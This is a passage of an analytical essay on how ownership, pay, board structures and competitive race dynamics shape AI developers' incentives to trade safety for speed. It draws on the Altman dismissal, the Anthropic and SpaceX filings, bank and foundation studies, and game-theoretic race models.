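Anthropic's trustees are the only people listed in the table who have formal power over a board and no financial interest in speed. They are also less directly involved in release decisions than OpenAI's safety committee, which belongs to a body that owns shares.

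### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board used such formal power on November 17, 2023, when it dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. But four days later it agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

Employees and Microsoft had forced the reversal. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. They had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86bn. Investors also pressed for Altman's return, and OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power.

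People still disagree about how far safety concerns led to the dismissal. Fried and Reiter say that safety was apparently part of the reason. An independent review that OpenAI commissioned found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. These accounts are closer than they sound. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, later said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and a board that learns of a release that way can hardly use its legal powers to stop it.

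### Can guardians do more harm than good?

Fried and Reiter use the term "mission guardians" for people who appoint their own successors and can override investors in the name of a wider purpose. Critics usually worry that people in charge of a company's mission will give in to commercial pressure. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also take drastic steps without thinking hard enough about the consequences, because they don't answer to investors or share their gains and losses. Guardians can then hurt investors and also damage the cause they meant to protect, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

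Their other example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 these directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states sold Unilever stock. In 2022 Unilever went against the directors' wishes and gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream there permanently.

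Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI's directors nearly wiped out the value of the investors' stakes and may have made the company less safe. Several senior researchers, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, later left to start competing companies.

The danger is real, but the argument rests on very few cases. Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever had guardians like these, and the failures at two of them don't show how often the arrangement works without public conflict. At Ben & Jerry's, disputes stayed private for some two decades before 2021. They also mention that Unilever's market value fell by billions and its chief executive left, but some of that had other causes, including a failed £50bn bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business.

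It is even harder to show that OpenAI became less safe, because nobody knows what would have happened if the board had left Altman in place, and the researchers might have left anyway. Their departures could have intensified the race between developers, but Sutskever's new company said at its 2024 launch that its first product would be safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until it had built it.

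Another reading of the episode is that the board's power was badly designed. The directors had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, but employees and investors held the practical power. Employees could all move to a company with the money and computers to employ them, and most had shares that would be worth far more if Altman returned. On this view, the board had so little power that the episode can't show what happens when a mission's guardians have too much.

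A version of the developer example shows how the two readings fit together. Suppose the board blocks the fast plan, which would have cost outsiders $100bn on average. Outsiders lose nothing if the staff accept the decision, but they lose $150bn on average if the staff walk out and release a similar model elsewhere with fewer precautions. Blocking the plan then helps outsiders only if the chance of a walkout is below two-thirds. In November 2023 more than nine in ten employees signed the threat to leave. Guardians who can't keep the staff may therefore do harm by using their powers, as Fried and Reiter warn, and they are in this position because of weak design.

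A better design would give the guardians a smaller power that they could use more often. Delaying a model for three months is less provocative than dismissing a popular chief executive and gives employees less reason to leave. OpenAI's safety committee can now delay a model's release. The board might have done better in 2023 with a narrow decision like this that it could explain to staff with evidence.

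Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to create special employee shares whose votes would break ties on some issues. A vote lets staff reject a trust's choice without threatening to destroy the company. It also gives influence to people whose shares gain value when the company moves quickly, so it could make the governance structure more stable without making the company more careful.

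Fried and Reiter approve of Anthropic's kill switch because guardians who can lose their positions will hesitate to hurt investors. The same threat of removal is a weakness for people outside the company. When caution costs the company money, as in the example with a rival, investors would have a financial reason to remove guardians who insisted on it, even if society would be far better off keeping them.

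### What large owners do to risk

Research on banks can partly answer whether powerful owners, such as controlling founders, make a company take more risk than its managers would choose. In *Ownership Structure, Deregulation, and Bank Risk Taking*, Anthony Saunders, Elizabeth Strock and Nickolaos Travlos (1990) studied 38 large US bank holding companies between 1978 and 1985. They reasoned that managers will protect their jobs unless they own a lot of stock, in which case they will act as shareholders want. Banks where managers held more of the stock took significantly more risk, and the difference was clearest from 1979 to 1982, when the government was deregulating banks.

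Luc Laeven and Ross Levine (2009) compared more than 250 banks in 48 countries in *Bank Governance, Regulation and Risk Taking*. They measured risk mainly by the Z-score, which Balla and colleagues also used for thrifts. Banks with a large owner who had a substantial claim on profits were closer to insolvency. Deposit insurance was associated with higher risk only at banks with such an owner, presumably because the owner had both a reason to exploit the guarantee and the power to do so.

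These findings conflict with those of Iannotta and colleagues, who found that European banks were safer when their largest shareholder held a bigger stake. The samples and years differ, and none of the three studies assigned owners to banks at random, so investors who like risk may have bought large stakes in banks that were already risky.

The owner's other holdings may explain part of the conflict. In *Large Shareholder Diversification and Corporate Risk-Taking*, Mara Faccio, Maria-Teresa Marchica and Roberto Mura (2011) found that European companies took more risk when their largest shareholder had investments in many other companies. An owner with nearly all their wealth in one company is in much the same position as a chief executive paid only in shares.

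At AI developers, founder control could therefore increase or reduce risk-taking, depending on how much wealth the founder has outside the company. The bank studies also don't account for a founder's beliefs about the technology, and they measure danger to the bank, not to other people.

### Foundations as owners

The closest precedents for OpenAI's structure are industrial foundations, nonprofit bodies that control ordinary businesses. They are common in Denmark, where foundations control the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping group Maersk and the drug company Novo Nordisk. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 77% of the drug company's votes but about 28% of its shares, an economic stake similar to the OpenAI Foundation's.

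*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies borrowed less than others, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that listed Danish companies under foundation control performed no worse than other listed companies. Foundation ownership therefore seems to make a business financially cautious, as mutual ownership did for thrifts, without obviously reducing profits.

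Selection could explain some of the Danish results. Founders usually hand a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, and a mature, profitable business can get by with little debt. There is more reason to doubt that the results apply to OpenAI, which is growing fast and needs outside money, and whose founders set up the nonprofit before there was a business. The results also cover only survival and debt, not harm to people outside the company.

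Thomsen and Henry Hansmann measured how separate a foundation's board is from the management of the company it owns, which they call managerial distance. Companies performed better when the distance was greater. This is likely because directors who help run a business find it hard to judge it from outside, which should apply to safety as much as to profit. The OpenAI Foundation scores poorly by this standard because its board overlaps with the company's, though Kolter's and Christiano's positions help.

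Foundation owners can also demand speed. In 2025 Novo Nordisk was losing ground to Eli Lilly in the market for weight-loss drugs. The Novo Nordisk Foundation pressed for faster and deeper changes than the company's board wanted, and the chair and the other independent directors left. The Foundation's chair then took over as chair of the company's board. The Foundation had no outside shareholders to answer to, and its purpose includes supporting research and humanitarian work, but its income depended on how well the company competed.

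## What the leaders of AI developers own and are paid

The people who decide when to release a model differ widely in how much of their own money is at stake. Elon Musk's shares in SpaceX were worth about $825bn in June 2026, while Sam Altman holds no direct stake in OpenAI. Leaders' exposure can be compared using delta, which measures how their wealth responds to a company's value, and vega, which measures how it responds to the volatility of that value.

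### Anthropic's seven founders

Anthropic's founders own nearly equal amounts. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, lists between 232 million and 244 million shares for each of them, and 240.6 million for Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Anthropic's filing gave no total, so Lichtenberg worked it out from a public benefit fund whose 846.8 million shares made up 5% of the company. That implies about 16.9bn shares. Amodei's delta follows in three steps:

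- He owned 240.6m ÷ 16.9bn, or about 1.4% of the company, so he gained about $14 for every $1,000 added to shareholders' wealth.
- At the $83 offer price, his shares were worth 240.6m × $83, or about $20bn.
- A 1% rise in the share price would therefore add about $200m to his wealth.

The chief executives in Jensen and Murphy's study gained $3.25 for every $1,000 their shareholders gained. Anthropic's offering diluted its founders' stakes slightly. *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) gives a fully diluted valuation of $1.49tn, which implies about 18bn shares and lowers Amodei's figure from $14 to about $13 per $1,000.

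The founders' vega is tiny by comparison. Each had 2.2 million options ready to exercise, and Amodei and his sister Daniela, the president, each received about 1.4 million in February 2026. Suppose a founder has 3.6 million options in all, with ten years to run and an exercise price of $83. With volatility of 50% and an interest rate of 4%, as in the earlier example,

vega = 0.01 × 3.6m × $83 × √10 × 0.231 ≈ $2.2m.

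The actual exercise prices are probably well below $83, because investors paid only $58.90 a share in the spring. Lower exercise prices would make vega even smaller. The founders are therefore in almost the same position as the leader in the earlier example who held only shares. They have a strong financial reason to avoid an accident that would ruin Anthropic, but no such reason to avoid one that would hurt only outsiders.

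Annual pay matters much less to Anthropic's leaders than the shares they own. Amodei was paid $18m in 2025 and his sister $16.4m, mostly in shares and options, according to *Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year*, a Reuters report published by KSL. A 1% change in the share price changes the value of Amodei's stake by about eleven times his 2025 pay.

The siblings' 2026 awards were larger. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, reports that each received 2.4 million restricted stock units in February and another 537,000 in July. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share later. At $83 these units are worth about $244m for each sibling. They pay out quarterly over several years while the recipient still works at Anthropic, and would not have paid out if the company had not gone public. Until November, the listing requirement gave the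 siblings an extra reason to go public, but a weak one, since all the 2026 awards together added less than 2% to the 240 million shares they already owned.

### What the 80% pledge changes

Each founder has pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic shares to charity. A founder with Amodei's holding would then keep about 48 million shares, worth $4bn at the offer price, and would gain $40m from a 1% rise in the share price instead of $200m. That is a little under $3 for every $1,000 added to the company's value, slightly less than the chief executives in Jensen and Murphy's study gained.

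A leader with a smaller stake gains less from a risky plan, so conscience can more easily outweigh the gain. If the fast plan in the developer example adds $5bn to the company's average value, a founder with a 1.4% stake would gain $70m from it. If the founder had given away 80% of that stake, the gain would be $14m. A founder who was as troubled by harm to outsiders as by losing $30m would therefore switch from the fast plan to the careful one after giving the shares away.

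The pledge may not have this effect today. Anthropic calls it voluntary and revocable in its filing (Dina, 2026, *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says*). The founders' delta stays the same until they hand over the shares. Mark Zuckerberg promised in 2015 to give away 99% of his Facebook shares during his lifetime, and he still owns roughly 13% of the company, now Meta.

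Someone with firm plans to give money away may want a higher share price as much as someone who means to keep it. At the offer price, 80% of Amodei's holding would pay for about $16bn of charitable work. The OpenAI Foundation may also want a higher share price, since it would then have more to give.

### Musk's awards at SpaceX

Musk's existing stake in SpaceX gives him by far the largest delta of any AI leader. Fortune (2026) put the stake at roughly 5bn shares, so a 1% move in the share price changes his wealth by about $8.25bn. In its filing, SpaceX counted 25.2 million shares as 0.2% of the company, which implies a total of about 12.6bn shares before the listing. Musk therefore owned about 40% of SpaceX and gained about $400 for every $1,000 added to its value.

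His salary is $54,080, but in 2026 the board also granted him two awards of restricted shares. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the conditions:

- The first award is for 1bn shares in 15 equal parts. The parts have market-value targets from $500bn to $7.5tn, and none of them vests until there is a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars.
- The second is for 302 million shares in 12 equal parts, with targets from $1.065tn to $6.565tn. It also requires data centres away from Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year.

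Bloomberg Government's *Musk Could Earn $760 Billion From His SpaceX Pay Packages* (2026) gives the awards' combined value if SpaceX reaches the top targets.

An all-or-nothing award can strongly reward volatility. The last part of the Mars award, for example, is about 67 million shares. Even if the colony already existed, Musk would get none of them if SpaceX were certain to be worth $7tn. If SpaceX instead had an even chance of being worth $8tn or $6tn, its average value would be the same, but Musk would have an even chance of getting all the shares, worth about $42bn.

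Option theory gives a formula for this. Suppose n shares vest only if the company's market value is above a target on one date, T years away. With P as the share price and σ as volatility, as before,

value = n × P × N(d₁)

vega = −0.01 × n × P × φ(d₁) × d₂/σ

where d₂ = d₁ − σ√T. To find d₁, use the earlier formula with the company's market value in place of P and the target in place of X. When the company is far below the target, d₂ is negative and vega is positive, so the leader gains from volatility. Once the company is safely above the target, d₂ becomes positive and vega turns negative, because a steadier company is then more likely to stay there.

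SpaceX was worth $1.77tn at its stock market debut. With ten years to go, volatility of 50% and an interest rate of 4%, the last part of the Mars award would have a vega of about $1.15 for every $100 of shares, meaning its value would rise by about that much if volatility rose by one percentage point. Ordinary ten-year options to buy at the debut price would have a vega of 73 cents, and plain shares have none. All 15 parts of the award together would have a vega of about $900m.

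That figure assumes the colony is certain to exist in ten years. An earlier Fortune (2026) article gave estimates of how long it would take, ranging from several decades to never. If the chance of a colony in ten years were 1%, and did not depend on SpaceX's market value, the award's vega would fall to about $9m. That is about a thousandth of what Musk gains from a 1% rise in the value of the shares he already has. So the Mars award probably has little effect on when SpaceX releases an AI model.

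The second award is more relevant to AI because it pays Musk for adding computing power. It replaced an xAI award that depended only on the company's valuation and on Musk staying. The new condition is very demanding, since the world generates only three to four terawatts of electricity on average. But SpaceX aims to start putting AI data centres in space in 2028, and progress towards that goal would also raise the value of Musk's existing shares.

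Musk can vote all of these shares before they vest. *Elon Musk bullet-proofed his $1 trillion ‘Mars-shot’ pay at SpaceX* (Gerut, 2026) notes that he will have almost complete control without meeting either goal. Musk has $825bn of shares, so the votes may be the more valuable part of the awards to him.

SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, holds 4 million options that originally vested according to free cash flow, which falls when a company buys chips and buildings. In January 2026 the board changed the terms so that 371,125 of the options vest for each $10bn of adjusted earnings before depreciation, a measure that spending on data centres does not directly reduce.

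### Altman's position at OpenAI

Altman's wealth barely changes with OpenAI's share price (delta) or the volatility of that price (vega). Dina (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* that he holds no direct equity and has only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run. OpenAI's nonprofit reported paying him about $76,000 in 2023.

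A leader who owns no shares gains nothing directly from a fast release, but also has less financial reason to be careful. An accident that wiped out OpenAI's shares would cost such a leader no shares, whereas a similar accident at Anthropic would cost each founder about $20bn.

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2024 that Altman's investments were worth at least $2.8bn and that some of the companies he had invested in did business with OpenAI. If OpenAI grows quickly, it will need more electricity and chips, and investors in suppliers of either could profit. This gives Altman some financial interest in OpenAI's expansion, but outsiders cannot calculate how much without knowing his current holdings and OpenAI's contracts.

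When a Vanity Fair interviewer asked Altman whether he did the job for power, he said that this "would be closer to true" than money. He also said that he wanted to have the most interesting and impactful job in the world and to leave a mark. These motives could favour either plan, because both being first with an important model and having a record without disasters bring standing.

Employees and investors brought Altman back after his dismissal in 2023, and he could still lose his job if they turned against him. He therefore has reason to care about the value of their shares even if he owns none.

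He now regrets not taking equity. He called its absence a "big trust-destroying thing", because most people do not think about money the way he does and so wonder what he wants. Their suspicion is partly reasonable, because shareholders, regulators and employees can estimate how much a launch is worth to someone who owns 1.4% of a company, but not how much it is worth to someone who wants to leave a mark.

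OpenAI is still private and does not publish a table of what its other leaders own. If it goes public, its prospectus will have to show the holdings of its directors and top executives, as Anthropic's did.

### Pichai and Zuckerberg

Sundar Pichai, who runs Alphabet, is a hired manager rather than a founder. His reported pay for 2025 was $10.9m, of which $8.8m was for personal security. US companies must also publish a second measure of pay that counts changes in the value of unvested shares, and by that measure he earned $213.9m.

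The second figure is a better guide to his incentives. Alphabet's shares rose by about 65% in 2025. If that rise explains the whole $203m gap between the two figures, his unvested awards were worth about $310m at the start of the year, and a 1% rise in the share price was worth about $3m to him. This rough estimate leaves out shares he already owned. Some of his awards also depend on how Alphabet's share returns rank against those of other large companies, which gives them some vega.

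Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1, but his stake of roughly 13% gives him about $130 for every $1,000 added to Meta's value.

| Leader | Gain per $1,000 added to the company's value | Gain from a 1% rise in the share price | Source of vega |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk (SpaceX) | About $400 | $8.25bn | Two awards with remote conditions |
| Zuckerberg (Meta) | About $130 | $1.3bn for each $1tn of Meta's value | Little or none |
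| An Anthropic founder | About $14 | $200m | A few million options |
| The same founder after giving away 80% | Under $3 | $40m | Few options, if any |
| Pichai (Alphabet), unvested awards only | About 14 cents | About $3m | Awards based on share returns |
| Altman (OpenAI) | Close to zero | Close to zero | None known |

These figures cover each leader's whole company. An AI accident that destroyed Anthropic would wipe out nearly all of its founders' wealth. Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX might survive such an accident on revenue from advertising, rockets or satellites, so its leader would lose a smaller share of a larger fortune.

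### What staff own

Anthropic's employees together own more of the company than its founders do. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, counts about 1.8bn staff options with an average exercise price of $2.91, and 1.1bn shares in other awards. These add up to about 16% of the company, compared with a little over 9% for the seven founders.

With shares at $83, an option to buy at $2.91 behaves almost exactly like a share. On the same assumptions as before, but with seven years to run, the vega of all 1.8bn options is only about $5m, while their delta is about $1.5bn. Staff who joined early therefore have a great deal of money that depends on Anthropic's value, but they gain almost nothing from volatility itself.

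Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, puts staff equity at $232bn for about 5,300 employees, an average of $44m each. A 1% rise in the share price therefore adds about $440,000 to the average holding. Most employees have much less than the average, because early staff own so much. Cameron cites one estimate that 600 of them hold more than $100m each.

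SpaceX also relies on equity pay and lets employees take part of their salaries in shares. It told investors that it puts a "heavy emphasis on equity compensation" to give staff an ownership mindset. *Musk Is Now a Trillionaire* (Funk, 2026) reports that SpaceX's listing made thousands of employees millionaires.

The timing of share sales can give staff a financial reason to move quickly. Before a company goes public, its employees can usually sell only when the company arranges it, at a price based on a recent valuation. In October 2025, OpenAI let current and former staff sell about $6.6bn of shares at a valuation of $500bn. A successful launch shortly before such a sale raises the price, and any harm from the model may appear only after staff have their money. Once the company is public, staff no longer depend on a single sale date.

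How much staff can sell also matters. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell 10% of their Anthropic shares on the first day of trading. In the original $60bn example, the leader with 1% of the shares would prefer the fast plan only if they sold at least about 61% of their holding before the outcome was known. After selling 10%, the leader would still firmly favour caution. The restriction on early sales was therefore useful, though its effect will fade as staff sell more.

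Equity also affects whether employees speak up. Someone with many unvested shares loses them by resigning in protest. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents warned departing staff that they could lose even their vested equity if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the threat and said it had never carried it out. An employee who has sold a few million dollars of shares can object at less financial risk, so Anthropic's listing may have made some of its staff more independent.

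### Does another billion change anything?

Courtney Yu of Equilar, a firm that collects data on executive pay, told Reuters that founders typically own enough shares to live off them and take little annual pay. Altman said there was no more "stuff" he wanted. If very rich people no longer care about money, their delta (how much their wealth changes with the share price) is a poor guide to what they will do.

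Whether the founders' wealth has weakened their incentives depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls as a person gets richer. With the logarithmic utility in the earlier examples, a person with $20bn gets as much satisfaction from another $1bn as a person with $20m gets from another $1m. On that assumption, the founders' incentives are as strong as before, because the amounts at stake have grown in proportion to their fortunes.

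Suppose instead that each doubling of wealth is worth half as much to a founder as the one before. Going from $20m to $20bn takes about ten doublings, so the next doubling would be worth about a thousandth as much as the first. A founder who already had $20bn would hardly notice the gain from a fast release.

The same founder might hardly notice the loss from an accident either, if enough money was safe elsewhere. The seven founders offered 23.6 million shares in Anthropic's listing, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026) reports that they raised nearly $2bn. If they sold equal amounts, each received about $280m before tax. They sold only about 1.4% of their shares, so on paper their wealth still depends almost entirely on how Anthropic does. But $280m is enough to live on comfortably for life, and having it removes much of the personal fear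 that might otherwise make a leader careful.

With logarithmic utility, the sale changes very little. In the original example, a leader prefers the fast plan only if their outside wealth is more than six times their stake. A founder with $20bn of shares would need more than $120bn in other wealth to prefer it.

The actions of boards and leaders suggest that money still motivates very rich leaders to some extent, or at least that boards think it does. SpaceX left Musk out of its annual share awards because he already owned so much, but then granted him 1.3bn more shares to "further incentivize" him. Another possible reason for the grant is the votes attached to those shares. Rich people can also value wealth as a measure of success or as a means to other ends, as founders who plan to give most of it away may do. For people this rich, delta is probably best read as a measure of what they could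 gain or lose, and only as a rough predictor of how they will act.

### Pay linked to safety

None of the five developers appears to tie its leaders' pay to how safe its AI models are. The Amodeis' stock units depended on the listing and on their staying at the company. Musk's awards depend on market value, a colony and computing power. Johnsen's options depend on earnings, and Pichai's awards depend on time and share returns.

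After hackers broke into its systems, Microsoft said in 2024 that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on meeting security goals. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller bonus that year and received about $5m instead of nearly $11m. His total pay still rose to $79m, because most of it came from shares.

Choosing what to measure is also difficult. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 workers, nine of them employees of the rig's owner, Transocean. Transocean still paid its executives safety bonuses for that year because its overall incident rate had been low. After public anger, the executives gave the money to the victims' families. An AI developer that paid its leaders for a low number of reported incidents could also end up rewarding them in the year of a disaster, and would give them a reason to report fewer incidents.

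Pay tied to safety might influence a hired executive or a team leader whose other holdings are modest, but it would have to be enormous to influence a founder. A $10m safety bonus is worth as much to someone with $20bn of Anthropic shares as a 0.05% rise in the share price.

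## Competition, the need for capital and belief in a mission

Ownership and pay affect how much a leader gains from a fast release. The leader's willingness to take risks also depends on how close the nearest rival is, how much money the company needs, and what the leader thinks will happen if somebody else builds the technology first. Ownership and pay don't determine these factors, any of which can matter more than the company's legal form.

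### A race between two teams

The best-known model of an AI race comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which they later published as a journal article in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The model has these parts:

- Capability, c, is how fast a team could work without precautions. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ.
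- Safety, s, is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Enmity, e, is how much a team dislikes a rival's victory. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. With an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

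Suppose Team A has a capability of 0.7 and Team B has 0.5, both teams know this, and enmity is 0.5. If A took complete precautions, B could win by choosing a safety level just under 0.8. A would then cut its safety level to retake the lead, B would cut again, and so on.

The cutting stops when B no longer gains from it. To win, B must be 0.2 less safe than A, so winning is worth s − 0.2 to B, where s is A's safety. Letting A win is worth 0.5 × s. The two are equal when s is 0.4, so A wins with a 60% chance of disaster. In general, if Δ is the leading team's advantage in capability, the winner's safety is

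s = Δ/e

or 1 if the advantage is at least as large as the enmity. Both teams would have been better off if they had agreed to take complete precautions. A would still have won, and the result would have been worth 1 to A and 0.5 to B, instead of 0.4 and 0.2.

Only the enmity of B, the runner-up, enters this calculation. Even if the leaders of the company in front gave away all their shares, they couldn't take more care without losing, because the strength of B's desire to win limits how careful they can be.

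Armstrong and colleagues also found that more teams usually mean more danger, and that ignorance is safest. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In 2013 they thought real teams were close to the first row, since nobody knew how hard powerful AI would be to build. Today, developers and customers can try each developer's models as soon as they come out. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considers slow for the company and blames partly on its models falling behind in practical quality.

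Greater secrecy would not necessarily help. Armstrong and colleagues note that it can interfere with building trust, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that it makes public debate about the dangers harder.

The model is most useful for showing the direction of each factor's effect, because its percentages depend on invented units. It also assumes a single race with one winner, whereas AI developers release models repeatedly and can catch up after losing a round.

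### What newer models change

*To regulate or not* (2019) replaces the single choice with a race over many rounds. Careful companies pay for precautions and move at normal speed, while careless ones move faster but risk a disaster that hurts only themselves. A large enough prize can make carelessness profitable even though the careless company bears the loss.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) builds on a later version of this model. Suppose skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast, the prize is very large and there is no regulator. The payoffs then imply that the companies as a group do better by being safe once the risk of disaster exceeds 33%. But companies that copy what works for others settle on safety only when the risk exceeds 78%. Between those two levels of risk, they race even though they would all gain from stopping. Since the calculation leaves out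 harm to outsiders, society would want them to stop at a risk below 33%.

A regulator that is likely enough to catch careless companies can close this gap. However, paying private inspectors only for the violations they catch works badly, because inspectors who deter violations lose their income. Bova, Di Stefano and Han recommend paying inspectors unless they miss a violation they should have found.

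Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that when rivals race, researchers have less time to study models at each level of capability before more capable ones arrive, and so know less about safety at every stage. A careful company that wins a fast race could then have a more dangerous model than a less careful company would have had in a slow race.

A further model connects the race to profit caps and charitable pledges. Under a windfall clause, companies promise in advance to donate much of any enormous profit from AI. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added such a promise to the race of Armstrong and colleagues. If the winner gives away a share τ of the prize, and the companies consider the donations a fraction d as bad as a disaster, enmity is multiplied by

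(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

Suppose both teams in the example promise to donate 80%. If they value the donations as highly as their own success, d is 0 and enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.1, which is less than A's lead of 0.2, so A takes complete precautions. If they strongly dislike the causes that would get the money, with d at 0.9, enmity falls only to 0.36 and A's safety rises to 0.56, and if d is 1 the promise has no effect.

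This result is more hopeful than the earlier analysis of caps, because it comes from making defeat less painful. But every competitor has to make a promise, and the losers have to like whoever benefits from it. Neither OpenAI's cap nor the pledges by Anthropic's founders gave rivals much reason to worry less about losing, because the cap sent the excess to OpenAI's own nonprofit and the pledges bind no other company.

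### What capital did to OpenAI's form

Competition also makes a company spend more, and the money usually comes from investors who could invest elsewhere. OpenAI changed its ownership form twice, each time because it needed far more money than the old form could raise.

OpenAI could not pay for the computing power and staff it wanted with donations, so it created a capped-profit company. Microsoft invested billions, but in December 2024 OpenAI said that it again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted conventional equity.

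Investors wrote the demand into their contracts. In late 2024, some set a two-year deadline. In 2025, the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead a $40bn investment, but could cut the total to $20bn if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI replaced the capped claims with ordinary shares in October 2025.

The cap became a problem because investors could put their money into a rival with the same prospects and no cap. A capped company therefore has to offer them something extra, which becomes harder as the sums grow. A company whose prospects improve can still lower its cap, as OpenAI did. Suppose an investment either fails completely or pays its maximum, m times the money put in. An investor breaks even on average only if the chance of success is at least 1/m, which is 1% for a cap of 100 times and about 14% for a cap of seven times.

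Investors were much more flexible about control. OpenAI kept its nonprofit in charge after the restructuring, even though it gave up the limit on returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, offered shares that do not let the public outvote its founders, and its strategic partners mostly hold non-voting stock. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had nevertheless raised $141bn. So the need for capital seems to work mainly against limits on profit, at least while investors expect the people in control to pursue growth.

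This pressure does not affect all developers equally. Alphabet and Meta can pay for much of their AI work from advertising.

### The bills of 2026

AI developers now need so much money that few sources other than major investors and the stock market could supply it. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that Anthropic raised $65bn in a single private round in the spring of 2026. Ortutay and Condon (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to sell shares to the public* that SpaceX raised a record $86bn in its June listing. Primack (2026) writes in *Anthropic files for its IPO* that AI companies need more investment because even their enormous revenue isn't keeping pace with their spending.

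According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's 2025 accounts show revenue of $13.07bn and costs of $34bn, close to half of which went to Microsoft, OpenAI's investor and largest supplier of computing power.

Anthropic is under less financial pressure than its reported net loss of $80.7bn for the first half of 2026 suggests. Mowshowitz explains that the loss came from revaluing notes as the company's share price rose. Its cash flow was positive by $3.9bn, and it still had $131bn of the money it had raised. However, he puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800bn, a figure that covers more than the $417bn of leases in its filing.

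Rohan Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes that boards work out the cost of delaying a model by 90 days before they approve its launch. If Anthropic's $800bn in commitments fell due evenly, 90 days of payments would come to about $20bn over a ten-year schedule or $39bn over a five-year one. Anthropic could pay either sum from its cash, and it would still have income from the models already on sale.

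A delay of a few months would therefore be expensive but affordable. The greater danger is that customers leave during the delay and the company can't pay for the computing power it ordered in expectation of rapid growth. Purchase commitments like these make a long slowdown much harder than a short one, whatever duties the directors have.

### Leaders who don't want the money

A leader without a profit motive can still want to win. Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI as a nonprofit, partly in response to Google. In a 2015 email to Musk before the founding, later made public through their litigation, Altman wrote that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first.

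The race model can represent such a motive. If W is how much a leader values their own team's success, R a rival's success and D a disaster, then

e = (W − R)/(W − D).

Here are three invented leaders, each running the second-placed team in the earlier example. The units don't matter, because enmity is a ratio.

| What the runner-up's leader cares about | Own success | Rival's success | Disaster | Enmity | Winner's safety |
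|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their shares | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| The world, and trusts the rival | 100 | 90 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| The world, and fears the rival | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

A profit cap or a gift of shares could change the first leader's enmity but not that of the third, who has no financial motive and is the most dangerous of the three. Altman's lack of direct equity and the Anthropic founders' pledges are therefore weak evidence of how willing they are to race. Their views of their competitors may be better evidence.

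Anthropic openly describes its work as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, labs focused on safety should be at the frontier (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). Dario Amodei made a similar argument in September, writing that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

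Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes a "race to the top", rather than racing for its own sake, in which other companies copy good practices to compete for staff. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices attracted them, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practices. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

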